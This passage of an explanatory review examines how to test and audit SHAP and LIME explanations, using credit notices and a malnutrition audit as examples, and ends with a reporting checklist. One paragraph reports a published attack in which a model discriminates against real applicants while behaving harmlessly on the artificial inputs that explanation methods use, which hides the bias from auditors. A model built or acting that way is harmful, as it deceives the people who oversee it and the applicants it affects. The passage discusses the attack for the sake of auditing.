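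The treatment of interactions is harder to justify. In the team's example, a short credit history and heavy use of available credit raise the log-odds by 4, but only when they occur together. Late payments add 3 and recent credit inquiries add 2.5. The Shapley values split the 4 equally between credit history and credit use, so a notice with two reasons names late payments and inquiries. Yet correcting either the credit history or the credit use would lower the log-odds by 4, more than correcting the late payments or the inquiries would. If the credit-use figure were a mistake, the notice would give the applicant no reason to check it.

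Sufficiency and comprehensiveness disagree here too:

| Notice | Shapley total | Sufficiency (low is good) | Comprehensiveness (high is good) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Late payments, inquiries | 5.5 | 4 | 5.5 |
| Late payments, credit use | 5 | 6.5 | 7 |
| Credit history, credit use | 4 | 5.5 | 4 |

Sufficiency gives the same result as the bank's procedure, while comprehensiveness scores late payments and credit use higher. Comprehensiveness, measured with a reference just above the cutoff and the same number of reasons as the real letter, seems the better fit because the notice is meant to help people correct errors and improve their applications.

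Shanklin and colleagues leave the question open, partly because testing one factor at a time can also miss causes. If either of two problems is enough to trigger a penalty, fixing only one leaves the penalty in place, so neither gets credit for it. Testing everything in the letter together helps, because a letter that names both problems gets credit for the penalty. A letter with room for only one reason would still get no credit.

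### An audit with a flat curve

A removal test can also produce numbers that are hard to interpret. Ralinirina, Ralaivao and colleagues (2026), in *A Formal Methodological Framework for Auditing Robustness and Fidelity in Explainable AI*, audited SHAP and LIME on models that predict malnutrition levels in Madagascar. The data had 253 records and 83 features, and the audit used 30 test records. The team replaced the top $k$ features with their averages and computed

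$$F_k = 1 - \frac{|f(x) - f(x \text{ without the top } k)|}{|f(x)|}$$

with a tiny constant in the denominator to avoid dividing by zero. The averages for two of the models were:

| Model and method | 3 removed | 10 removed | 41 removed | 82 removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| XGBoost, SHAP | 0.620 | 0.620 | 0.620 | 0.620 |
| XGBoost, LIME | 0.622 | 0.621 | 0.621 | 0.620 |
| Neural network, SHAP | 0.839 | 0.734 | 0.703 | 0.735 |
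| Neural network, LIME | 0.984 | 0.957 | 0.773 | 0.734 |

The paper describes a score near 1 as a noticeable change in the prediction, but the formula gives 1 when the prediction doesn't change at all. The last column is almost useless for judging the explanations, because with 82 of the 83 features replaced, the inputs for SHAP and LIME are nearly the same. The interesting result is that XGBoost's score was already 0.62 after three removals, which means that its output moved by an average of 38% of its original value.

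Ralinirina and colleagues blame the model's overconfidence, arguing that its outputs are so close to 0 or 1 that removing any features shifts them by a similar fraction. But their description of the method implies that overconfidence would push the scores close to 1, not to 0.62.

A simpler explanation is that XGBoost relies on about three features and both methods found them. This fits the consistently high rankings of rice production, rainfall anomalies and market prices. If so, the flat curve is a success for both methods. Removing three random features would have helped test this. A score near 1 would mean the methods had found the important features, and a score of 0.62 would mean their rankings were no better than random. The averages could also hide differences between predictions, with some changing a lot and the rest staying the same.

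For some records, SHAP gave every feature a contribution of zero, which the team attributes to near-certain predictions. Exact contributions can all be zero only if the model's output equals the base value, and measuring fidelity error would show whether it did. If the two values differed, the software or the choice of output was wrong.

The misreading also affects the team's Trust Score, which averages $F_k$ over the removal levels and then averages the result with a measure of stability under noise. For the neural network, removing LIME's top three features changed the output by 1.6%, while removing SHAP's top three changed it by 16%. SHAP had found features that mattered more to the network, but LIME got the higher Trust Score, 0.812 against 0.729, partly because the score is higher when removing features changes the output less.

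### Unrealistic inputs

A common objection to removal tests is that they run the model on unrealistic inputs, such as a half-grey photograph. If the score falls, the removed features may have been important, or the model may behave strangely on such inputs.

*Back to the Baseline* (Picard, Boissin and colleagues, 2025) tested over 15 attribution methods on the image classifier ResNet-50 with more than 2,000 images. The methods' ranking on the deletion test changed a lot depending on what replaced the deleted pixels, such as zeros, averages or noise. The paper also proves that this happens even for linear models, where replacing features with zero and adding random noise favour different methods.

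Which feature appears more important depends on how the features are changed. For $f = x_1 + 5x_2$ at the input (10, 1), setting a feature to zero changes the output by 10 for $x_1$ and 5 for $x_2$. Adding noise between 0 and 1 instead changes it by an average of 0.5 for $x_1$ and 2.5 for $x_2$.

Insertion rankings were more stable, but because of a flaw in the test. About 80% of the insertion score came from images far from the model's training data, so methods scored well mostly by quickly making the image look normal again. Picard and colleagues also found that replacements removing more information produced stranger images. For each model, they generate a replacement image that activates none of the features in the second-to-last layer, which improves this trade-off but does not remove it.

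Another remedy is to remove the top features from the training data, train a new model and compare its accuracy with that of a model trained after random removals. Sarpong and Commey consider this one of the more defensible tests. The new model is trained on inputs with missing features, so such inputs no longer differ from its training data. But it is a different model, and if two features carry the same information, it can use the one that remains even though the original model used the one the evaluator removed. This is a serious drawback for a lender that must report what its own model scored.

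Unrealistic inputs also make cheating possible. Sarpong and Commey describe an attack in which a model discriminates against real people but behaves harmlessly on the artificial inputs that LIME and KernelSHAP use, so the explanations don't reveal the discrimination. The lender's evaluator can reduce all these problems by taking replacement values from similar real applicants and checking whether the ranking of methods stays the same when the replacement values are chosen a second way.

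### What an outside auditor can check

All of these tests require running the model on new inputs, which applicants and campaign groups usually can't do. In *Auditing Local Explanations is Hard*, Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg (2024) study an auditor who sees only a sample of people, the decisions about them and the explanations they received. In their setting, an explanation is a region around $x$ and a simple classifier that should match the model there. The auditor wants to know how often the match is poor.

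The locality $\lambda$ is the smallest share of the population that falls inside any explanation's region. The auditor needs other people inside the region to check the explanation, so the required sample grows roughly as $1/\lambda$. If a region covers one applicant in 1,000, a sample of 1,000 contains about one applicant inside it. Provably, no auditing method can do much better in the worst case, and a sample of about this order is enough if $\lambda$ isn't too small.

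In high dimensions, an explanation can cover an extremely small share of the data. For a simple dataset made of three nested spheres in $d$ dimensions, a linear explanation of a point $x$ on the outer sphere is provably either wrong for at least a sixth of its region or covers at most $3^{1-d}$ of the data. With 20 features, that is less than one data point in a billion. Shrinking the region to $x$ alone removes all error, but the explanation then conveys only the model's decision at $x$.

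Their definition leaves out SHAP, which has no clear region. Fidelity error is much easier to audit, because anyone with the score and the full explanation can check the sum. But explanations that assign the whole score to income would pass that check every time. Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg conclude that meaningful auditing needs a third party with more access to the model. Explanations can still help such an auditor examine the model itself. *XAudit* (2022) found that explanations greatly reduced the average number of queries an auditor needed to make. The worst-case results were much less encouraging, however, and the work assumed the explanations were correct.

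### When an explanation is informative

A faithful explanation may reveal little beyond the prediction $f(x)$. An explanation that only repeats $f(x)$, for example, is perfectly faithful but adds no information. Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2025), in *Informative Post-Hoc Explanations Only Exist for Simple Functions*, start with the set of models consistent with what someone already knows, such as all decision trees. The prediction rules out some of these models, and the explanation may rule out more. The explanation counts as informative if the remaining set is less flexible than the set left by the prediction alone, as measured by how well its members can fit random labels.

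By this standard, SHAP isn't informative about decision trees of unlimited depth. The SHAP values at $x$ depend only on the average output and on the outputs for inputs that share at least one feature value with $x$. A deep enough tree can match all of those and still give almost any output on other inputs. The result also holds for GAMs whose curves are trees of unlimited depth, although SHAP recovers a GAM's terms exactly. For example, SHAP gives the right contribution for an income of $58,000, but the curve could jump at $58,001.

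SHAP becomes informative if the tree's depth has a known limit. Another remedy is for the provider to guarantee that the explanation changes only slowly within a stated distance of $x$. Günther and colleagues prove that this works for gradient explanations of models with bounded gradients.

The negative result is narrower than the paper's title suggests. It concerns what can be inferred from one explanation about the model's behaviour on other inputs, and it allows for models far more erratic than most lenders would use. The positive results are also weak, because they show that an explanation gives some information about that behaviour but not how much. A lender can still make each applicant's explanation more informative by stating the maximum depth of its trees or publishing the curves of its GAM.

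### A reporting checklist

Sarpong and Commey begin their checklist with the model and output being explained, the definition of a feature, and the reference. With those stated, a short report on an additive explanation could contain the following:

| Item | Details to include | What it tests |
|---|---|---|
| Fidelity error | Output scale, base value, inputs, sample size, a high quantile | Whether the sum matches the output |
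| Explanation complexity | Unit, zero threshold, any component budget | How many contributions the reader gets |
| Infidelity | The changes used and why readers care about them | Whether the contributions predict changes in the output |
| Comprehensiveness or sufficiency | The claim being tested, the number of features, results for random features | Whether the listed features matter, or are enough |
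| Replacement values | Their source, and results with a second choice | Whether the ranking depends on artificial inputs |
| Access and guarantees | Who can rerun the model, known limits on its complexity, any stability guarantee | Whether outsiders can check the explanation and learn from it |
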